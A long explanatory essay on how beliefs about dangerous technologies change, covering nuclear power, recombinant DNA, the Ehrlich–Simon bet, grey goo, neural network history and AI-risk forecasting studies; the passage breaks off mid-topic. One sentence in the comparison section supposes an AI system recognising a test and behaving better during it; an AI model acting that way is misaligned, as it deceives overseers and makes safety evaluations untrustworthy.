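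The test sets no deadline, which is a well-known weakness. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme may recover, so Lakatos could never tell a scientist that it was time to abandon one. Lakatos accepted that a person can rationally stay with such a programme, provided she admits how poor its record is. An astronomer who stays too long may waste a career. A government deciding how to treat advanced AI may have to act before either camp's repairs have had time to succeed or fail, and it can reasonably take precautions against a danger it thinks unlikely.

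## What happened to assumptions in earlier technology debates?

Some earlier debates over dangerous technologies are old enough that we can see what each side still believed decades later. This section starts with nuclear power because three serious accidents tested the same assumption in many countries.

### Nuclear power after three accidents

Supporters of nuclear power assume that engineers and regulators can make a serious reactor accident unlikely enough to accept, while opponents think they can't. Three accidents seemed to support the opponents: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011.

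Sweden built twelve large reactors and connected them to the grid between 1972 and 1985, according to *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026). The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt used the country to test Sabatier's Advocacy Coalition Framework, under which a major policy change requires a shock from outside the policy field. That requirement doesn't specify what happens between the shock and the new policy.

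The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, had supported nuclear power and resisted calls for a referendum. A week after Three Mile Island, with an election due in September, they agreed to hold one. In an article on the referendum, Nohrstedt examined whether politicians had learned from the accident or acted to protect their political interests. He found that short-term interests were important and that learning was less prominent, contrary to what the framework predicts. His dissertation, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*, draws on internal government documents and reaches the same conclusion. Agreeing to a 1980 referendum helped keep the issue out of the 1979 campaign.

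The vote is poor evidence of what Swedes believed. Pawlik and Zylka point out that every option on the ballot included an eventual phase-out, so voters who thought reactors were safe and wanted to keep them could not express that view. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out, and Sweden finished the reactors it was still building.

Chernobyl was a far worse accident, and its fallout reached Sweden, but the government decided not to bring the phase-out forward. That is hard to explain if accidents mainly work by making people more afraid of reactors. Nohrstedt's dissertation finds that the mobilisation of a minority coalition cannot adequately explain the decision either, and that a combination of "rational learning" and political strategy explains it better. So people can learn from an accident without becoming more afraid. No Swedish plant used the Soviet design of the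 Chernobyl reactor, so a minister could reasonably conclude that its failure was weak evidence about Swedish reactors.

Nohrstedt also found that the rival coalitions stayed stable, as Sabatier's theory predicts. Markard (2015) found that the Swiss coalitions also mostly held together after Fukushima, but beliefs within them became more varied, and by 2013 a majority of those involved supported a transition to other sources of energy. Some of them had evidently changed their views without changing sides, which a count of each camp's members would miss.

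Sweden's nuclear phase-out did not last. Lönnroth (2006), in *Tjernobyl plus 20*, reported that the government had shelved the 2010 date and that policy now depended on balancing industrial competitiveness against climate change. The two reactors at Barsebäck had closed, but extra capacity at the other plants had largely replaced them. Public opinion was becoming more favourable to nuclear power in every age group, so the shift is hard to attribute simply to younger voters replacing older ones. Closing the remaining reactors would also have been expensive. According to NTI's *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out*, they produced 42% of Sweden's electricity in 2008, while wind produced 1.4%.

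Holmberg and Hedberg (2017), in *The Will of the People?*, trace the later changes in Swedish nuclear policy. Parliament voted in 2010 to allow new reactors, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens turned against nuclear power again in 2014, and most Swedish parties have reversed their positions over the years. The 2014 change came with a new government, so it at least partly reflected a change in who held power. By 2026 Sweden was planning to build reactors again.

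Germany's reversal in 2011 looks more like a change of belief. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of German reactors by an average of twelve years. She suspended the extension three days after the earthquake that struck Fukushima, and at the end of June parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. Merkel, who had trained as a physicist, told parliament that she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she was convinced it would not materialise in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards. She said that it now had. She named the premise, explained why the event counted against it, and changed her policy accordingly.

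There are reasons to doubt that this was the whole story. In May 2011, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Merkel had suspended the extension two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed for almost six decades, and the party lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, an undergraduate thesis from 2014, describes the decision as the outcome of a four-decade struggle between two coalitions and denies that it was impulsive. In 2024 Merkel's party adopted a programme that called for keeping the nuclear option open. She may well have changed her mind, but it seems unlikely that most of her party did.

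Observers can also overestimate the effect of accidents. Hultman and Koomey point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident, when the industry already faced serious economic obstacles. Yet many people blame the accident for the end of reactor building in the United States.

On the whole, the accidents seem to have changed the political risk of supporting nuclear power more than they changed beliefs about its safety. Some people in the field expected this. *Waiting for the Nuclear Renaissance* (2010), published months before the Fukushima accident, predicted a full-scale revival in Europe and North America "barring some unforeseen nuclear disaster". The exception covered any nuclear disaster, whatever it showed about the safety of other reactors.

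### The scientists who withdrew a warning

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*), and later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and one of Berg's students was interested in growing it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

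The worry became more urgent in 1973. By that summer, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* working genes for resistance to an antibiotic. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. Berg and his colleagues assumed that such work might create an organism that spread disease and that nobody could retrieve. They did not say this was likely, and they admitted that the hazard was hard to judge. They asked for a pause "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards", which set a condition for ending it.

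In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume work under safety precautions. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed breeding a weakened *E. coli* that would quickly die if it escaped, and volunteered to do it himself. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

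Within three years of the letter, some scientists who had supported the pause were arguing that the danger was much smaller than they had feared. Curtiss (1977) now considered experiments with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, harmless and called for looser rules. By October of that year, Berg had also changed his assessment, and he opposed a bill in Congress to regulate the research.

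Their case rested mainly on the biology of K-12. The strain came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s, and after decades in laboratories it was too feeble to establish itself in people. Almost all experts in infectious disease agreed that a piece of foreign DNA could not make it infectious. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* explained in 1977 that to cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to infect people, settle in the right part of the body, make them ill and pass to somebody else. Each of these abilities depends on many genes working together, so a gene that makes a bacterium more poisonous will not also make it spread. In experiments that supported this view, NIH researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

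In December 1979 Berg explained that he and his colleagues had wrongly imagined in 1974 that laboratories would use many strains, including some that could live in the gut. He doubted that they would have raised the alarm as they did if they had known that nearly everyone would adopt K-12, and how secure it was. Berg had revised a supporting assumption about which bacteria researchers would use. He could still hold that some combinations of genes and microbes would be dangerous. By early 1980 the NIH had relaxed most of its requirements for work with K-12, but it kept stricter rules for experiments with dangerous pathogens.

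James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had also signed the 1974 letter. Distillations reports that he later called the pause "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of." He turned out to be largely right about K-12. But he was already arguing for an end to the pause at Asilomar, before researchers had done the risk experiments, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than Berg's that people respond to data.

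Many people objected to the relaxation. Berg (1995) recalls that some scientists and public officials had earlier been certain that lifting the moratorium was a blunder. In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked what right scientists had to make irreversible changes to living things, a question no experiment on K-12 could answer. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the discussion had narrowed to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic and neglected other hazards, such as those to laboratory workers.

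The molecular biologists also had reasons to want the danger to be small. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg was tired of the politics, and in 1977 he told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". But critics could check the evidence about K-12 for themselves, and the most important judgement came from specialists in infectious disease.

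Molecular biologists came out of the controversy still holding a more basic assumption, that they had the right to regulate their own research. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH while it was relaxing its rules, writes that this shared belief became the controversy's central theme. A commentary republished by the Center for Genetics and Society fifty years after Asilomar says that the meeting's legacy lies in self-regulation rather than in its specific rules. It calls the meeting "near-mythic" and says that people now hold it up as a model for other technologies. Molecular biologists had seen Congress come close to taking control of their field, which gave them more reason to defend their independence.

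### A bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich believed that a growing population would run short of natural resources. The economist Julian Simon believed that shortages lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, so that resources become cheaper over the long run. In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, bought $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten on paper. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in total after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him.

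Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, yet all five metals became cheaper after adjustment for inflation. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88 even before that adjustment. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Neither man changed his view of the larger question. Ehrlich told the journalist John Tierney that the bet meant nothing, and he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are fine so far. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but called that a minor point beside the planet's declining ability to absorb human damage. Some of Tetlock's experts made the same excuse about timing. Ehrlich's claim that the prices were a minor point was less convincing, because he had agreed to the test and picked the metals himself.

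Simon offered to bet again for up to $20,000, and Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed fifteen bets on measures such as global temperature, tropical forest and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He said it was as if he had proposed a bet on athletes' performances and they had answered with one on the condition of the track. Simon and Ehrlich were each confident about the measures their own theories treated as important, and they never agreed on a second bet.

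The first test, Simon's bet with Ehrlich, fell in a decade that happened to favor Simon. A recession held down demand for metals in the early 1980s, and the price of tin collapsed after an international agreement to support it failed in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) checked how the same bet would have turned out in other years, and found that Ehrlich would have won roughly six in ten of the ten-year bets that began after 1900. Ehrlich therefore had some justification for treating his loss as weak evidence.

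That does not show that Ehrlich was right about resources. Metal prices often rise for years and then fall sharply, so someone can lose most ten-year bets and still be right about the trend over a century. Simon's claim was about the long run, and a decade of metal prices is weak evidence for or against it. The two men would have learned more from a series of bets over different periods, or from a bet on the amount of metal that mines could supply at a given price. Because they made only one ten-year bet on prices, Ehrlich could dismiss the result and Simon could treat a fortunate decade as proof.

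### The inventor of grey goo

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described molecule-sized machines he called assemblers that would build products atom by atom. He supposed that they would also copy themselves. In the worst case, according to a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Drexler called this "grey goo", and the phrase became better known than most of his technical work.

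In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that nobody would need self-copying machines. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed in place inside it, would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the runaway replicator scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he added that no physical law rules it out.

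Drexler abandoned the supporting assumption that molecular manufacturing would rely on self-copying machines, but he kept the core assumption that it is possible and could be very dangerous. His concern moved from accidents to deliberate use. He now thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with such powerful machines amid economic and strategic competition, including building weapons that do not copy themselves. This was a narrower change than some newspapers reported. The Sydney Morning Herald quoted him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology.

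Drexler changed his mind by working through the design. No accident or failed forecast prompted the revision, because nobody had built either kind of machine. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he says that further study had shown replicating assemblers to be needlessly complex, and that his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) had already described the alternative. His view had therefore changed at least twelve years before the 2004 paper that made the change widely known. In the meantime, anyone who judged his beliefs by his most famous warning would have been wrong about them.

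Drexler's account of the delay is partly self-serving. In 2006 he blamed the fear of nanomachines on people who misread his book, which had said that sensibly designed assemblers would be harmless. But the same book had warned that the world could not risk certain kinds of accidents with them. He was more candid in 2004, when he said he had deliberately described the worst case because he feared that people would be too taken with the benefits to consider the risks. He regretted the catchy name "grey goo" but still thought that leaving out the risks would have been irresponsible.

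He also had a reason to want grey goo forgotten. He said the scientists running the American government's nanotechnology programme had treated molecular manufacturing as taboo, partly because they associated it with swarms of nanobots. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told him that the machines he described were impossible, and many other scientists dismissed them as science fiction, according to Physics World. Withdrawing the scenario did little to answer their doubts about whether the technology could work.

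Drexler did not change his position on that question. He presents a 2006 review by the National Research Council as a milestone, although in the passage he quotes the council wrote only that the performance of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". In the same year he predicted that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products within hours. Nobody has built one in the twenty years since, but he gave no date, so the evidence against his prediction builds only slowly.

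### What kind of evidence changed which beliefs

| Episode | Evidence | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Three accidents | Laws, timetables and party positions | Each coalition's basic view of reactors, in most cases |
| Recombinant DNA | Experience and experiments with one strain | Estimates of risk, then the rules | The belief that scientists should regulate themselves |
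| Ehrlich–Simon bet | Five prices over ten years | Almost nothing | Both men's views of population and resources |
| Nanomachines | A better design on paper | The expected route to disaster | The belief that the technology is possible and dangerous |

Beliefs changed most clearly when somebody investigated a specific causal claim. Experts could study whether K-12 can live in the human gut and whether a nanofactory needs parts that copy themselves, and their answers changed the minds of people who had publicly taken the opposite view. An accident is more dramatic, but people can disagree for years about what it shows, and meanwhile politicians have to respond to frightened voters. The bet had the most precise terms, but neither man's beliefs really depended on the price of tin in 1990.

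Berg and Drexler also had something left to defend after conceding. Berg could say that caution had been sensible when nobody knew the risks, and Drexler could keep warning about weapons. Ehrlich could not concede as easily, because admitting that resources were not running short would have undermined the argument that had made him famous. People in AI debates may likewise find it easier to revise a premise if they can do so without leaving their camp.

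Each kind of evidence is harder to use for AI than it was in these cases. K-12 was the same strain in 1979 as in 1975, so four years of safe experience with it were some evidence that a fifth would be safe. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and the pessimists fear that a more capable model will behave differently. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a bacterium cannot do.

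The AI camps also have no agreed measure of how close people are to losing control of AI. Ehrlich and Simon, by contrast, could look up a price, and in the old dispute over neural networks (programs that learn from examples), rival researchers could eventually run both approaches on the same task.

Drexler could remove grey goo from his forecast by redesigning the machines, because self-copying ones were both more dangerous and worse products. But AI customers often want systems that can plan and act without supervision, and those abilities worry pessimists most. A design that was both safer and more useful could still persuade a pessimist, and optimists expect engineers to find one.

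Four famous cases are also a poor sample. Writers on AI remember Asilomar and grey goo because the feared disasters never came, and such stories suit anyone who expects warnings about AI to look foolish in time. Asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are at least as relevant, and in those cases the reassurances were wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency in 2013, examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four were false alarms. Their list has its own bias, since it includes only warnings that somebody had called false, and the agency favours precaution. Disputes that ended quietly, because one side lost interest or accepted the other's evidence, are unlikely to appear in any list.

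## Did earlier disputes in AI research end by persuasion or by replacement?

Starting in the 1950s, AI researchers had a long dispute over a core assumption about where a machine's intelligence should come from. Supporters of symbolic AI wanted programmers to write knowledge down as symbols, such as words and logical statements, with rules for reasoning about them, while others wanted neural networks to learn from examples. Symbolic AI dominated for decades before neural networks displaced it in most of the field. Enough time has passed to see which researchers changed their minds, which did not, and which joined the field later.

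### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns into two classes. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. After a wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights. If some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this rule will eventually find one.

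Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leaders of symbolic AI at MIT, examined what such a machine could never learn. The best-known example connected with their book *Perceptrons* (1969) is "exclusive or". The machine gets two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so the threshold *t* cannot be negative. Each input alone must produce a yes, so the weights *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*. Any weights that meet these conditions also make *a* + *b* greater than *t*, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

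The book's theorems also covered perceptrons with a set of fixed detectors in front of the weights, each connected to some of the inputs. Such a perceptron can determine whether an odd number of inputs is on only if at least one detector is connected to every input. For it to determine whether a drawing is all in one piece, the detectors have to take in more points as the picture grows.

A network with a second layer can easily compute exclusive-or. One unit responds when at least one input is 1, another responds when both are, and the output is 1 when only the first unit responds. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good rule for training the units in the middle. Their proof covered only one layer, and they presented their doubts about more layers as intuition, writing that researchers should investigate "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to many layers] is sterile".

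Many people later remembered Minsky and Papert's hunch as part of their proof. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines the "official" version of events, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that progress with neural networks was impossible and that AI had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this version came out of symbolic AI's rise as an institution, with its own funding and lines of authority to justify. Researchers could interpret the same proofs in quite different ways. Although the theorems stayed the same, the official history changed when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

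Olazaran's *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) traces how the dispute closed for three groups of network researchers. Bernard Widrow at Stanford took his learning methods into signal processing, where they worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic methods and built a robot called Shakey. That project began in 1966, so the group was changing course before Minsky and Papert's book came out, though their arguments were already circulating. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, aged 43. Of the three cases, only the Shakey group's looks much like a conversion to symbolic AI.

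### Backpropagation and the ImageNet result

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train a network's middle layers. Their method, backpropagation, replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It works backwards from the error in the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or. Others, including Paul Werbos in 1974, had described the idea earlier.

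Minsky and Papert were not persuaded. In the prologue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they said that little of significance had changed since 1969 and doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert complained that the standard history cast him in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. He admitted that some hostility lay behind the original research, but he still thought people were exaggerating what the new networks could do.

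Doubt about scale was reasonable for a long time. Banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but on many other tasks simpler statistical methods did as well or better. Symbolic AI was declining in those years too, mostly because statistical methods were replacing it. Then researchers got much larger datasets and much faster chips.

The clearest test came from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs where all five were wrong.

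| Year | What the winning program used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by hand | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Features designed by hand | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Deep neural network | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Deep neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Deep neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Deep neural network | 3.6% |

Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built the program that won in 2012. They had trained it partly on extra images, but even without those its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The losing programs also learned from examples, so they were not symbolic AI, but people decided which features of an image, such as edges and gradients, they should learn from. The contest therefore tested one part of the old assumption, that human experts have to supply the important structure.

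Some established researchers changed position, though not always quickly. At the contest's workshop that year, people argued over whether the result would carry over to finding objects within a scene. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, who had worked on computer vision since the 1980s, tested this with three colleagues. Their network beat the best previous score on a standard test by more than 30%. Eugene Charniak, who had written his doctoral thesis under Minsky, changed his methods twice. He left symbolic AI for statistics around 1990, and in 2018 he published a textbook on deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), where he admitted he had been slow to catch on.

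Other researchers did not change their assumptions. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began entering common-sense facts by hand into a system called Cyc, and he continued until he died in 2023. Hinton had also spent decades defending an unpopular assumption, and he turned out to be right.

Most of the people who now work on neural networks never had to change their minds about them, because they entered the field after 2012. NeurIPS, the field's main conference, drew fewer than 2,000 people that year and about 13,000 in 2019. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers and institutions responded to deep learning, attributes resistance to new ideas more to the position and influence of the people already in charge than to age alone.

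### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), drew a general rule from the outcome. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that over 70 years, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built in what they knew, which helped at first, but progress levelled off until somebody succeeded with more search or learning. He writes that the chess researchers whose methods lost "were not good losers". They said brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played.

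The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson", that AI still relied on human ingenuity, only in different places. People had built convolution into the network that won ImageNet, which let it recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture, and people had also labelled the photographs. Brooks added that computing power would not keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, accepted much of Sutton's history but pointed out that a program can generate endless data by playing Go against itself, whereas data on rare diseases will always be scarce. He argued that a model still needs some human knowledge of how the world works when it has too few examples to learn from.

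Later evidence on Brooks's example favoured Sutton. In 2020 researchers at Google tested an image network with most of the convolutional structure removed. It did somewhat worse than the older design when trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million images, but matched or beat it when trained on up to 300 million, as Sutton's rule predicts. The results also support Welling, because the hand-built structure helped when examples were limited.

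Sutton sets no date for his rule that general methods win in the long run, so any success for hand-built knowledge can be counted as temporary. The symbolic assumption had the same weakness. Researchers who started after 2012 have mostly seen Sutton's rule confirmed, and they may be as slow to question it as Minsky's generation was to question symbols. Sutton has said that language models may not be an example of the rule, since they learn so much from human writing.

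### A critic from outside

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) attacked symbolic AI while it was still dominant. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill mostly doesn't consist of following rules. An experienced driver sees what matters in a situation without checking a list of facts, and Dreyfus thought this ability depended on having a body and a life among other people. He expected programs made of explicit rules to succeed at narrow tasks and then stall.

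Dreyfus was largely right about the rules. Programs that encoded experts' knowledge were useful in the 1980s but failed on cases their designers had not foreseen, and nobody managed to write down common sense. In 1992 Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, borrowing Lakatos's term.

Dreyfus did worse with chess. In 1965 he pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. He replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. This was true of the sentence his critics quoted, but his argument implied more. He had said that good players "zero in" on promising moves, and that a machine that counts through the alternatives soon faces too many. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus then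 argued that chess is cut off from the rest of life, so the success of brute force there is not evidence about everyday intelligence.

With that defence, he kept his core assumption but gave up a supporting one, that expert chess requires something like human perception. The distinction was fair, but he had used chess as evidence while the programs were bad at it.

Neural networks were a harder case for Dreyfus, because they do not depend on written rules. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart welcomed their return, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had human needs and a humanlike body. Language models have no bodies and cope with much everyday context, though people dispute how well they understand it. Dreyfus had a strong argument against one way of programming computers and extended it to computers in general, much as Minsky and Papert's readers extended a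 proof about single-layer networks to all neural networks.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck thought opponents of a new idea hardly ever convert. BeerLab's *Max Planck on how science progresses* quotes two versions of the remark from his autobiography. In one, a new truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. In the other, "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". But other physicists seem to have accepted Planck's own early work on heat little more than ten years after first ignoring it, too soon for a generation to have died out.

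David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested Planck's claim by recording whether and when British scientists accepted evolution after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Nintil's *Age and science* reports that 50 of the 67 scientists had accepted it within ten years. Their average age was 39.6, while those who still refused averaged 48.1. The holdouts were older, as Planck would expect, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, and younger converts were no quicker to accept evolution than older ones. About three-quarters of the sample had therefore changed their minds rather than being replaced by a new generation. Many of them may have changed their views less than this suggests, however, because a naturalist could accept that species evolve and still doubt natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how they do.

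The pattern varies a great deal between disputes. Nintil also describes Frank Sulloway's analysis of 28 controversies from 1543 to the 1960s, covering almost 4,000 scientists. Those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea, but the link with youth was strong for Freud's theories and absent for some others. Older scientists led the acceptance of plate tectonics. Peter Messeri (1988) followed 96 North American earth scientists and found that those who had accepted the idea that continents move by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, probably because they had secure jobs and could risk being wrong. Young scientists are also no better at avoiding error, and were just as likely as older ones to believe in polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contamination.

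Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, asked what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, usually in their fifties or sixties. They compared these scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had lived, to account for the growth and decline that most subfields go through anyway.

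After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. The increase was largest for the most cited work, with the number of papers in the top 1% rising by about 38%. The additional authors were mostly established scientists from other fields rather than beginners or the star's old rivals. Few of the 452 stars had been in a position to block anyone. In the five years before they died, only three sat on grant review panels and three more edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous figure.

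People often cite this study as proof of Planck's saying, but it measured who published, not whether anyone had resisted a new theory. The newcomers brought in different sources and more recent ideas, but their papers generally did not overturn the subfield's existing assumptions. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to sciences organised differently from biomedicine. AI research is organised very differently, with a few companies owning most of the computing power.

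Planck's distinction between persuasion and replacement is also hard to apply to the newcomers. A biologist who enters a subfield after its star scientist dies counts as a replacement there, but she may have had to change her own thinking to make the move. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) suggests that moving between fields is one way individual scientists renew themselves. Old and young scientists also work together, and *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* finds that biomedical papers are most likely to use new ideas when a young first author works with a more experienced last author. The 2012 ImageNet paper had that arrangement, with Krizhevsky as first author and Hinton, then 64, as last.

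### How much is conversion?

Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, use a method from evolutionary ecology that splits a change into what newcomers bring, what leavers take away and how far those who stay have changed. For the share of researchers who use some approach, it can be written as

*R* × (change in share) = *i*(*N* − *A*) − *e*(*L* − *A*) + *rC*

*A* is the share at the start, *N* the share among newcomers, *L* the share among leavers and *C* the average change among stayers. The variables *i*, *e* and *r* are the numbers of newcomers, leavers and stayers, each divided by the field's original size. *R* is the field's new size divided by its original size.

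In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 10 use neural networks. Over ten years, 20 of the other 90 retire, and half of the remaining 70 switch to them. If 20 newcomers join, all using networks, the share of researchers using networks rises from 10% to 65%, and conversion accounts for 64% of the change. If 300 join instead, the share rises to 91%, and conversion accounts for only 11%. The older researchers are equally open-minded in both cases. In a field that grows quickly, newcomers will account for most of the change even when many of the original members are persuaded.

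Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of more than 23,000 works of fiction from 1850 to 1940. Writers entering and leaving the field contributed more to the change in topics than writers switching subjects did, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Novelists have less reason than scientists to abandon a topic because of evidence, so this result probably understates the role of conversion in science. In Hull's sample, by contrast, everyone was already an adult scientist in 1859, so all the change he measured came from scientists changing their minds.

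The shift to deep learning seems to have involved both persuasion and replacement. Many specialists in vision and language switched within a few years of 2012, once they could try the new method on their own problems and see that it worked better. But the field grew so much that these researchers probably account for a minority of the total change. Opinion about AI risk can shift in the same two ways. If a poll of AI researchers shows more concern than one taken five years earlier, the original respondents may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have joined the field.

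## What do studies that question the same people twice show?

Researchers can tell a change of mind from a change in who answers only by asking the same people the same question at two or more dates, a method called a matched panel. Several studies have done this with questions about AI. In some, people heard arguments between the two dates. In another, the researchers simply asked again nine months later, after AI systems had improved.

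### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. They discussed these threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

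Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions that won't be settled soon enough to embarrass them. Two findings fit that explanation, namely that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

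The first finding is weak evidence of bias, since someone who thinks the danger will come from AI far more capable than today's should expect a few calm years followed by a dangerous period. The second is harder to excuse, because these people misjudged what the others thought even after four months of discussion with them.

Some readers doubted that the tournament was a fair test of argument. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, a longer and better-informed discussion should have narrowed the disagreement between the two sides.

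### Eleven against eleven

The institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their views. The journal *Risk Analysis* published their paper on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

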